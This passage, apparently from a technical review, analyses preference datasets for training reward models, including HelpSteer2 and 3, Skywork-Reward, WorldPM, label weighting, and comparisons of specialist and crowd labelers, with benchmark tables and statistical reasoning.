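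Researchers have since used the ratings in other ways. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) treats HelpSteer2's five scores as separate goals and tests whether a model can follow different combinations of them. *ORBIT* (2026) uses the first HelpSteer to test steering toward helpful, coherent and concise answers. NVIDIA moved on to a third version, *HelpSteer 3*, in March 2025, for which it added Translated as a partner alongside Scale AI.

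## Skywork-Reward and WorldPM, filtered and unfiltered large collections

NVIDIA paid for all its HelpSteer2 labels, including those it later discarded. Developers can also download dozens of existing preference datasets for free. Two teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether such data needs filtering. Skywork AI, a research group at the Chinese company Kunlun, got little out of a large public pool until people and language models had filtered it. The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models trained on 15 million pairs of forum answers, with users' votes as the labels, and found that filtering the pairs made little difference.

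### Choosing 80,000 pairs out of 378,000

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) began with seven public datasets containing about 378,000 preference pairs. About 93% of these came from Magpie, a collection in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. The other pairs came from HelpSteer2, from a safety dataset, and from a set of well-written answers with planted flaws.

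The researchers ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two answers. They kept the top 30% in math and in coding, and the top 10% of everything else. They manually lowered the scores of pairs from weaker Llama models, because ArmoRM's scores for them seemed too high. From the safety data they kept only difficult prompts where an earlier version of their reward model ranked the answers correctly, since adding all the difficult prompts made the model worse at general comparisons.

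This left 81,973 pairs. People had labeled only 17% of them, GPT-4 10%, and ArmoRM the remaining 73%, so the set was carefully selected rather than carefully labeled by people. Liu and colleagues compared it with their unfiltered 378,000 pairs and with a popular mix of about 700,000 pairs from other public sources.

| Training data | RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
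| Popular mix, 700,000 pairs | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Skywork's sources, 378,000 pairs | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Skywork's selection, 82,000 pairs | 92.5% | 93.8% |

Most of the lead over the popular mix came from using different sources, although the paper presents the result as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. Filtering those sources added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, but it also removed almost four-fifths of the data.

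The selection may also have suited RewardBench in particular. About 5,000 prompts overlapped with the test, but scores rose by about half a point when the researchers removed the overlapping pairs, so the overlap doesn't explain the high scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on six other benchmarks, where the original 8B model averages 66.4% and the version without the overlapping prompts averages 65.1%. A reward model that Skywork later trained on the 700,000-pair mix averages 65.9%. The training settings differed somewhat, but the five-point lead does not appear on these benchmarks.

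### Forty million pairs and about a hundred thousand human checks

For the second version of Skywork-Reward, released in 2025, Skywork collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, language models had written the prompt, the answers or both. The team used the first version's 80,000 pairs, minus those with overlapping prompts, as a seed set and had labelers check pairs under a strict protocol.

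Before a labeler saw a pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge that particular pair. Labelers had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could also ask leading language models for help, but they had to make the decision themselves. The team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that labelers couldn't decide.

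Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, did this work over about nine months. They were trained but not specialists, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that such labelers may lack the expertise for some math and coding problems. At the reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have labeled around 100,000 pairs. Each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 to label, so the total was probably between $8,000 and $80,000.

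The human labels then guided language models, which labeled many more pairs. Skywork repeated the following steps eight times:

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labeled, and tested it on pairs that people had checked.
2. For each human-checked pair, a program searched the pool for similar ones. It retrieved eight if the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly. If the model was right and gave the correct answer probability p, the program retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
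3. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combined repeated answers from each model, and then combined the models' verdicts.

This first stage covered about a million pairs. In the second stage, Skywork processed the rest of the pool without human labeling. It kept a pair if the choice of the best reward model from the first stage matched the existing label, and otherwise used the language models to decide. Skywork also trained a separate reward model on human-checked labels alone. About 5 million pairs passed without new labeling because their original label matched this model's choice and that of either the language models or the best reward model.

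Skywork kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. An 8B reward model trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. The base model also mattered a good deal. The 8B model was built on Llama 3.1, and a Qwen3 model of the same size reached 79.3% with the same pairs.

Skywork then reused part of the discarded data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, which raised the average from 85.8% to 88.6%. The filter discards labels that contradict its own models, so the swapped labels mostly record those models' judgment. Swapping would have gained nothing if the discarded pairs had been a random mixture of right and wrong labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 86% agreement on the pairs the filter kept and 92% on those it flipped, which suggests that most flips were right by Skywork's standard. Skywork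 lacked the resources to examine the discarded pool thoroughly, and some of those labels may reflect a minority taste rather than a mistake.

### How much came from people

Skywork tested the effect of curation on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed set did not improve the reward model. With curated data, scores kept rising as the set grew, most of all in the second stage, which added the most pairs.

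Random errors can't explain why the uncurated pairs helped so little. Even if 40% of those 12 million labels were wrong at random, they would carry as much information as 480,000 clean labels, six times the size of the seed set. The labels must have had errors in common, followed conflicting standards or repeated what the model had already learned. A model Skywork trained on nearly every popular public dataset at once averaged 68.9%, slightly below the 69.4% from the best single dataset. HelpSteer2 alone gave 63.6%, so being small and carefully labeled was not enough either.

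An 8B reward model beat the best earlier open model after training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. Training on the rest improved it further. This result doesn't show that a project could match it by labeling 290,000 pairs of its own, because these pairs had already been filtered from a much larger pool using human checks and several language models.

Skywork ran ablations, which add or remove one part of the process at a time, to separate the contributions of people and models. They cover only the first of the eight rounds because repeating the whole process was impractical. Filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human checking brought the model 2.3 points above the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over having them label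 without examples.

People therefore account for most of the measured gain in that round, although models helped them a lot. In a second experiment, the same labelers checked three comparable subsets of the data under different conditions.

| What labelers could use | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4% | 0.4 points |
| Also the model-written notes | 72.1% | 1.1 points |
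| Also search engines and language models | 74.2% | 3.2 points |

Unaided human checking was barely better than filtering by models alone. Models trained on the three subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. The gain of 3.2, from checkers who could look up facts or run code, is much more likely to be real.

Agreement rates show a similar pattern. On objective pairs, people without AI tools matched the human-checked labels 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and models combined with human guidance and similar examples 93%. However, those labels came from people who had used AI tools, which favors methods that also combine people with models.

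None of these experiments shows what share of the final 85.8% is due to people. The largest improvement came from the stage in which models labeled tens of millions of pairs, but without human examples, the models' own filtering had added almost nothing. This resembles Coyne's extension model, with language models as the labelers who apply someone else's judgment to new cases.

### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

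Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took their labels from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They drew two replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, counting the questioner's acceptance of a reply as an extra vote. This gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and measured the loss on several kinds of test during training.

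| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: planted errors, off-topic or incomplete answers | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily |
| Objective: six tests of math, code, knowledge and following instructions | No improvement | Weak improvement on two, worse on harder ones | Loss fell on all six |
| Subjective: judgments of which answer is better overall | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

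Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. On the subjective tests, the loss soon leveled off or rose. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, along with HelpSteer2's ratings and GPT-4's judgments. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 ratings "expert", but NVIDIA recruited its raters for fluent English.

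Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, their models relied on length and formatting more than the voters did. They quickly reached 82% accuracy on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where voters had preferred the shorter one. More data improved the second figure without lowering the first. Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 both tend to like long answers, so the models matched their preferences less well as they stopped favoring length.

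That can't be the whole explanation. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. People also disagree about what makes an answer good, and votes from programmers and mathematicians may not predict well what Chatbot Arena visitors want.

Reward models trained on smaller preference sets did better when they were first trained on the forum votes, and the benefit was largest for a small, carefully labeled set. Wang and colleagues trained 7B models on three preference datasets, with and without this first step. The extra training raised accuracy at spotting well-written but flawed answers from 64% to 82% with about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, and from 74% to 81% with a public mix of 800,000 pairs.

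### When filtering helps

For WorldPM, the researchers first trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and chose StackExchange because it gave clearly better results than Reddit or Quora. They then tried filtering, using a 72B reward model to remove every pair in which the reply with fewer votes got the higher score. The table shows the average over five benchmarks.

| Source | All pairs | After filtering |
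|---|---|---|
| Quora | 62.8% | 72.2% |
| StackExchange | 71.7% | 72.5% |

Filtering improved scores by more than nine points on Quora but by less than one on StackExchange, which has stricter moderation. On StackExchange, training on pairs separated by only one or two votes produced almost as good a model as training on pairs separated by more than ten. The subject of the questions, whether programming, mathematics or something else, also made little difference.

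The improvement on Quora doesn't prove that its voters were often wrong. If all the votes were random, the filter would keep only those that matched the 72B model's choices, and the smaller model would learn to imitate the larger one. The same problem affects another of the team's experiments, in which a model trained only on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected most strongly scored 16% on RewardBench. Reversing all its choices would give 84%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rejected votes express genuine preferences and belong in the data, while Skywork treated similar pairs as mislabeled and flipped them. Random votes would produce the same result, so the experiment supports neither view.

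What is clear is that filtering pays off more when some labels are much worse than the rest. Suppose a reward model gives every label equal weight and errors are random. Let s be how far the accuracy of n labels is above 50%, and t the same for m additional labels. The strength of the combined evidence is proportional to

(n × s + m × t)² / (n + m).

Adding a small batch increases this only if t is more than half of s. OpenAI's weakest labelers in 2020 were still about 15 points above chance on the hardest pairs. That is two-thirds of the average signal, more than the required half, which fits OpenAI's finding that filtering did not help. OpenAI's labels all came from one task and one set of instructions.

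Skywork's pool combined more than 40 sources with different purposes and labelers. A reward model trained on one public dataset, built from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, predicted Chatbot Arena votes correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, while one trained on a dataset of Arena votes reached 69%. When one source's labels tend to contradict the test's, t is negative, and removing them helps no matter how many there are. In Skywork's early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences also led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format.

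Skywork's failure with uncurated data is therefore compatible with WorldPM's success. A single forum with a fairly consistent standard can keep supplying useful labels, while an unsorted pool of other people's datasets mostly adds contradictions. The steady trend in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also came from a consistent source, one fixed reward model that supplied all 300,000 labels. Model size may matter too. WorldPM's clearest gains on objective tests came at 72 billion parameters, while none of the reward models in Skywork's second version exceeded 8 billion. Even WorldPM's 7B model got worse on some hard objective tests as its data grew.

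### Weighting labels instead of removing them

Later work also found many doubtful labels in public datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five datasets with an independent reward model, whose scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels in four of them. They then selected pairs from all five by both prompt quality and the reward model's scores, because neither was sufficient alone. The resulting mix was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results. But they used it to train policies directly with DPO, so the study doesn't show whether a reward model would benefit as much.

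Filtering gives each label either full weight or none. In the formula above, a weak label can do harm only because it counts as much as a strong one. If each label were weighted in proportion to how far its accuracy is from 50%, any label with more than 50% accuracy would help at least a little.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, describe a practical way to set such weights. They train a reward model on a large, noisy set and measure its loss on a small, trusted one. They then calculate how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less, adjust the weights, and repeat. Pairs that improve performance on the trusted set get more weight, so the method doesn't require defining a good label in advance.

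A test of the weighting method used about 155,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and a trusted set of 6,796 math, science and coding pairs that qualified people or automatic checks had labeled. On separate pairs of the same kind as the trusted set, a model trained on unweighted votes had a loss of about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 from guessing. The best of three methods that removed pairs reduced the loss to 0.619, and weighting reduced it to 0.578. When the removal methods kept only a small share of the data, they tended to keep pairs in which the longer answer had won, which may have taught the model to judge by length.

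Weighting also affected whether extra labels helped. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Without weights, the combination did worse than the human votes alone, much as Skywork's uncurated pairs had failed to help. Weighting made the combination better than either source alone. Weights computed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer can do the compute-heavy calculation once on a small model.

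The researchers also compared three ways to use a limited supply of trusted pairs. They could add all of them to 33,000 Arena votes as ordinary training data, use all of them to set the weights, or reserve 250 for the weights and train on the rest. Reserving 250 gave the lowest loss on new pairs for every supply size they tried.

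## HelpSteer3-Preference and labels from specialists

NVIDIA's third HelpSteer set is the first large human-labeled set described here to rely on specialists, who labeled just over half of its pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that language models now handle such varied and difficult tasks that judging their responses takes deep expertise. They trained the same base model on different parts of the set, so specialist-labeled data can be compared with the rest. But the parts differ in so many ways besides who labeled them that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the specialists' knowledge.

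### Four groups of labelers

The set has 40,476 samples. Each is a conversation with two possible responses, written by two of 17 different models.

| Subset | Samples | Required of labelers | Vendor | Source of prompts | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No particular expertise | Scale AI | WildChat | None |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | WildChat | None |
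| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Consider comments and coding style |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | ShareGPT | Penalize answers in the wrong language |

WildChat, like ShareGPT, is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but it is larger and more recent.

The requirements for specialists were fairly low. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on written feedback for the same prompts and responses, gives an undergraduate degree in a related field as an example of a sufficient qualification. The general labelers may well have included people with such degrees, since nobody screened them out. The science and general groups also came from a similar mix of countries, with 59% and 57% from the United States, 17% of each from Britain, and 10% and 11% from Canada. Some people may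 have worked on both subsets.

The guidelines also excluded many of the questions where expertise would probably matter most. Labelers had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and those outside the code group also had to skip tasks that involved more than trivial code.

Three to five people judged each pair, using the same six options as for HelpSteer2-Preference. They could search the web but not use language models. The researchers then filtered the judgments for agreement in the same way as before.

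### Agreement among specialists

After this filtering, the weighted kappa was 0.896 for general labelers, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual subset. The specialists agreed with each other no more than the generalists did. Wang and colleagues attribute the high values to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but filtering alone raises kappa, as it did for HelpSteer2. Even random choices among the six options would reach 0.83 after filtering. The paper doesn't report kappa before filtering, so we can't tell whether specialists were more consistent to begin with.

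Labelers disagreed about as much in the multilingual subset as in the general one, despite the lower multilingual figure. The average squared disagreement, calculated from the spreads in the paper, was about 0.9 in both. Translated's labelers called one response "slightly better" more often, while Scale AI's more often chose "better". Milder judgments are less spread out, which lowers weighted kappa. The vendors may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the two responses closer in quality.

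The labelers' written reasons differ by subject. About 62% of those in the science subset contain words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", compared with 49% in the general subset. This may reflect the labelers' training, but it could just as easily come from the questions, since tasks like writing a short story involve few facts to check.

### Reward models trained on each subset

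All the models in the next table started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were trained with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss that NVIDIA introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference. The researchers dropped RewardBench, where the best models scored above 95%, and used two harder tests.

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and its overall score is the average of the four. Its wrong chat answers are good answers with a planted error, sometimes a single changed word. It also varies the answers' length and formatting, such as headings and lists. The longer or more formatted answer is right in easy comparisons and wrong in hard ones. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

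| Training data | Samples | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 89.4% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Science, code and multilingual | 21,838 | 77.2% | 91.2% | 64.9% | 70.3% |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
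| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |

The third row covers all the specialist-labeled data and only that data, and the fourth covers the rest. They score almost the same on both tests. If specialist labels in general made a much better reward model, the third row should show some advantage, unless the difference in prompts cancelled it out.

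The reward model trained on the science subset did as well on RM-Bench as the one trained on the full set, with about an eighth of the samples. It also beat the model trained on the general subset by 1.3 points. This is the paper's closest comparison of specialists and generalists, because the two subsets share a vendor, a source of prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the guidelines. But on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where a science degree should help, the two models scored almost the same (79.9% and 79.8%). The whole lead came from code (68.5% against 63.1%), which the science labelers had been told to skip, so their judgments of code can't have produced it. As with HelpSteer2, training on the labels may have helped the model make better use of what it had already learned about correct answers.

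The models' training also differed less than the sizes of the subsets suggest. For each run, the researchers tried three learning rates, saved the model at intervals and evaluated each saved version. The best science model came after 60 updates and the best general model after 100, although the general subset is nearly four times as large. Training on the rest of the general subset therefore didn't improve results on these tests, which makes the science subset's efficiency less surprising.

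Differences of a point or two deserve little weight anyway, because each figure is for the best version from a small search and some results for combined subsets are odd. Code was the worst subset alone, but leaving it out of the full set lowered the RM-Bench score from 78.5% to 76.6%. Leaving out multilingual, the best subset alone, raised the score to 79.9%.

### The code labels and their instructions

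The labels from software engineers produced the lowest RM-Bench score of any subset. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions caused this. They asked these labelers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, because both matter to people who maintain a program. Coding questions in both tests are scored only on whether the program is correct, and the correct solutions in RM-Bench often have no comments.

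The other results fit this explanation. The preferred response was on average 19.4% longer in the code subset, compared with 8.7% in the general subset. The model trained on the code subset was the best of all on easy comparisons, where the longer or more heavily formatted answer is right, but hardly better than guessing on hard ones. Removing the code subset from the full set raised the score on RM-Bench's code questions from 66.1% to 68.4%.

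In one example from NVIDIA's description of the dataset, a user asks for a one-symbol change to a program. One response gives the corrected line, and the other reprints the entire function with the change. All three labelers preferred the full function, two of them because the user could run it or use it immediately. Their preference is reasonable, but a reward model trained on many such pairs can easily learn to score longer responses higher.

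The code subset still scored close to the general subset on coding questions, so calling it poor on code would be too strong. On RM-Bench's code questions it scored 65.5%, below the science subset but above the general subset's 63.1%. On JudgeBench's coding questions it scored 54.8%, compared with 59.5% for the general subset. That is a difference of two questions, since every JudgeBench coding score in the paper is a multiple of 1/42 and the test evidently has 42 questions. The code subset had the highest score of the four over all of JudgeBench, so the engineers' labels were useful, though not especially for finding correct code.

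Under Coyne's extension model, these labels contain no mistakes. NVIDIA wanted readable code, the engineers applied that standard, and the tests measured something else. A specialist's knowledge can only improve a reward model on the qualities the instructions cover. A team that wants correct programs might do better to tell labelers to run the code than to set stricter hiring requirements.

Work experience doesn't prevent plain errors either. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a program must scramble a sentence by reversing the order of the words, reversing the letters of each word, and then inserting each word's first letter between the others. Three labelers wrote feedback on the better of two programs. One considered it fully correct, and another thought it inserted the wrong letter, which depends on how one reads the ambiguous request. The third wrote that it failed to reverse the words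 or their letters, although it does both. Choosing between the programs was still easier than describing them accurately, since all three labelers preferred this one to the other, which reverses the words and their letters but never inserts the extra letters.

### Why the multilingual subset did best

The model trained on the multilingual subset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, the highest of the models that only output a number. RM-Bench is in English, so the labelers' command of Chinese or Korean can't have helped directly. More likely, the model learned less of a preference for length from these labels. The preferred response was only 3.6% longer than the other on average, the smallest gap of the four subsets.

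Wang and colleagues compared this model with the one trained on the three English subsets. When the right and wrong answers were both concise, the models picked the right one equally often, 84.7% and 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the right one concise, the multilingual model still picked correctly 78.3% of the time, but the English one managed only 59.8%. On JudgeBench, the English model was ahead by more than 4 points. The multilingual model therefore wasn't better at recognizing errors, only harder to distract. (The English model's taste for length also carried over to policy training, where answers became more than three times as long.)

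The reason these labels favored length less is unclear. A different vendor had trained the labelers, the prompts were older and perhaps simpler, and some comparisons must have depended on whether a response was in the right language. Any of these could have reduced the role of length, even if the labelers' judgments were no more expert.

### Older datasets on the same base model

The researchers also trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on three earlier datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. The one trained on INF-ORM-Preference, a selection from several public sets with human and AI labels, scored 76.3% and 66.9%. The one trained on Skywork-Preference, a cleaned version of Skywork's 80,000 pairs, scored 73.6% and 64.9%.

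Training on the full HelpSteer3-Preference set raised the RM-Bench score by 1.2 points over HelpSteer2-Preference, with more than four times as many samples. Training on the general subset, which is twice the size of HelpSteer2-Preference and was labeled in much the same way, brought no improvement. NVIDIA's higher-quality 2024 labels compared well with both its larger set and the AI-labeled collections, which supports careful checking more than it supports using specialists.

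The paper's headline improvement is much larger, from a previous best of 70.1% to 82.4%, but the models compared were built on different base models. NVIDIA's own earlier reward model, trained on the HelpSteer2 labels with Llama 3.1 as its base, scored 70.7%. The same preferences on Llama 3.3 gave 77.3%. None of that 6.6-point gain came from new labels, though some of it may have come from changes to the training recipe rather than from the base model.

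The choice of starting model mattered even more for generative reward models, which write a critique of each response before scoring it. A model already trained to reason scored 82.7% on RM-Bench after training on the full set and 81.7% after training on the HelpSteer2 data. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had not been trained to reason, scored only 72.5% after training on the full set. A reward model that can reason through an answer apparently depends less on the labels to find the errors.

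### The missing control

Measuring what expertise adds would require specialists and non-specialists to label the same pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference has no pairs labeled by both groups, so the prompts and responses differ in every comparison between its subsets. In most comparisons, the vendor or the instructions differ too.

The science subset would be a good place to start. Three crowd workers would judge each of its 4,918 pairs under the same guidelines the specialists used, for a total of about 15,000 judgments. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that Skywork paid, this would cost between $1,500 and $10,000. The researchers would then train two reward models from one base model on the same pairs, one with each group's labels. They should not filter each group's labels for agreement separately, because the two models would then train on different pairs. They would need several runs per group,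 because gaps of a point or two can arise by chance. They would also need a test whose answers come from neither group.

For code, the experiment would also need to vary the labeling instructions. Engineers and crowd workers would each label the same programs twice, once for correctness alone and once with comments and style included. That would separate the effect of the labelers' knowledge from the effect of what NVIDIA asked them to look for. A developer would also want a version with equal budgets, in which the money saved on specialists buys crowd labels on more pairs. Another preference set, MultiPref, used in *ResponseRank* (2025), already has two labels from people with relevant graduate degrees and two from crowd workers on each of its 10,461 pairs.

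### Later sets in medicine, counseling and law

Since 2025, several teams have built reward-model data for fields that NVIDIA's labelers did not cover. They often call this data "expert", but the experts' role varies widely.

In some sets, an expert wrote an answer but nobody compared it with an alternative. *PrivMedChat* (2026) uses a physician's reply to a patient as the preferred answer and has a small Llama model, instructed to avoid detailed diagnosis, write the rejected one. A reward model could do well on such pairs by learning to tell physicians' writing from Llama's. Some of the pairs used for AMIE, a medical dialogue system, also treat the expert's answer as better by default. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) reports a version of this problem. The experts' answers were shorter and more specific than AMIE's, so the researchers rewrote AMIE's answers in the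 same style.

"Expert" can also describe the prompt. In one of their tests, Driss and colleagues used "expert" votes from Arena, which come from the roughly 5.5% of its data with sophisticated, specialized prompts. Arena selected these votes by prompt, without checking who voted.

In other work, specialists checked labels instead of choosing them. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two experts reviewed 200 preference labels on answers to people seeking counseling. They agreed with 92% and 85% of the labels, and with each other 87% of the time. The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2 with and without the new data, but this comparison tests the value of adding counseling examples, regardless of who labels them. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has legal annotators write scoring criteria and verify pairs that a program or language model has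 already scored. It keeps only the pairs on which the annotator and the machine agree, which excludes cases where a lawyer would overrule the machine. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a language model produced the training labels, and three other models checked its labeling.

When specialists do supply the scores, the sets tend to be small. Six medical and biology experts rated 500 multiple-choice questions for *MedGUIDE* (2025), and a reward model trained on their ratings scored the other 15,500. Cost is an obvious reason. *ProMedical* (2026) relied on largely automated criteria, which experts audited, for its 50,000 training pairs. To settle its reference labels, it paid ten experienced physicians $4 per item, nearly six times the top of Skywork's price range. Given the break-even prices for random errors, paying this much makes sense only if physicians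 correct mistakes that most other labelers share.

The best evidence on that point comes from *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It collected 7,034 medical pairs from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3-Preference, which evidently still contained some medical questions, and had three physicians relabel each pair. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians matched the original labels only 60 to 64% of the time.

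If errors are independent, a single physician is right about 82% of the time by the physicians' common standard, and the original labels are right 66 to 72% of the time. One physician's label would then carry as much information as two to four of the originals. The gap may reflect a systematic difference between clinical and lay preferences, as Lyu and colleagues describe it, but ordinary carelessness among the original labelers would produce the same figures. The physicians may not have been especially careful either. The project took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five minutes and $2.16 per pair. If those five minutes cover all three labels and at least two further reviews, each step took about a minute.

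Those further reviews concerned checklists for grading answers. GPT-5.1 drafted a checklist for each question from the physicians' majority choice, and physicians revised it. The researchers then trained a small policy, using a language model to grade its answers against the checklists. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the policy's score rose from 40.6% to 46.9% with the drafts and to 51.0% with the revised versions. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, however, the drafts did better, with 85.3% against 81.7%. Both versions started from the physicians' choices, so the experiment measures the effect of their editing but not of their labels. Lyu and colleagues have both the original labels and the physicians' labels for the same 7,034 pairs, which is almost exactly the control that HelpSteer3-Preference lacks, but they did not train a reward model on either set.

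## Experts and crowd workers judging the same outputs

MultiPref includes pairs that both specialists and crowd workers judged, while HelpSteer3-Preference does not. In a large study of machine translation, professional translators and crowd workers also rated the same texts. The translation research goes further, because Google later trained scoring models on each kind of rating.

### Four labels on every pair

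The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released MultiPref in 2024 to study which comparisons need human labels and which a language model can handle. Ai2 recruited labelers through Prolific, an online platform for paid participants, according to its announcement, *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024). *ResponseRank* puts the number of labelers at 227. Two experts with relevant graduate degrees and two crowd workers judged each pair, and each could prefer either response or call a tie. The MultiPref paper calls the experts "expert crowdworkers", which is a fair term because they had degrees and also did paid tasks online.

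In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts labeling a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting "tie" as an answer. About a quarter of all the labels are ties, and the rest favor the second response by 1.78 to 1. Two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree on about 36% of pairs, so the experts' kappa is only about 0.2. Jha gives no matching figure for the crowd workers, but on 27.6% of pairs the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. If pairs that are easy for one group also tend to be easy for the other, this suggests that the crowd workers agreed with each other on at most about 55% of pairs.

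Jha compared the groups only on the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of them and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha attributes this to the choice of whom to hire, but four people from a single population would produce nearly the same figures. If every labeler, expert or not, picked the most popular answer to a pair 66% of the time and each of the other two answers 17% of the time, any two labelers would agree on 49% of pairs. Two groups of two, each unanimous on the same pair, would give different answers 21% of the time and, if the popular answer isn't a tie, name opposite winners 10% of the time. A better test, which Jha doesn't report, would split the four labelers into two mixed groups, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and check whether those groups disagree less often than the original ones.

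Two other results suggest that much of the disagreement is between individuals. Experts and crowd workers ranked the six models behind MultiPref's responses in the same order. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the researchers who created the benchmark and the experts they recruited gave different answers on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. These two groups, both with a claim to expertise, differed about as much as experts and crowd workers did.

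There is some evidence of a real difference between the groups. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three matched the crowd majority more often than the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha suggests, but has not tested, that these models had learned from crowd workers' preferences. If the pattern holds more widely, a project that filters its labels with language models, as Skywork did, could discard specialists' labels slightly more often than crowd workers'.

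*Diverging Preferences*, *ResponseRank* and Miranda don't compare a reward model trained on the experts' labels with one trained on the crowd workers'. *Diverging Preferences* trained reward models on majority votes or on all four labels, and *ResponseRank* used one label per pair, drawn at random from the four. Miranda varied the mix of human and GPT-4 labels and found that a reward model trained with about 37% human labels scored higher on RewardBench than one trained only on human labels. Jha only conjectures that the choice between experts and crowd workers would affect a reward model.

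### What the disagreements were about

In 39% of MultiPref's pairs, labelers disagreed about which response was better, and at least one of them had a strong preference. *Diverging Preferences* examined a sample of these pairs by hand and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | Share of disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% |
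| Unclear request | 20% |
| Formatting | 20% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% |
| Technical level | 10% |

Two rarer causes, each at 5% or less, also concern refusals. A specialist's knowledge would mostly help with the 14% that involve errors. It would help less with technical level. In one example, a user has overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. A physicist can say which answer is more precise, but has no special insight into which one this user would rather read.

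These shares may understate the value of expertise, because a mistake that all four labelers missed causes no disagreement and so can't appear in the table.

Majority voting removes disagreement from the data without resolving it. A reward model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 80% on disputed pairs, compared with 79% on pairs where no one opposed the majority. Training on all four labels lowered both figures to about 66%, so that model also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

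### Translators and crowd workers

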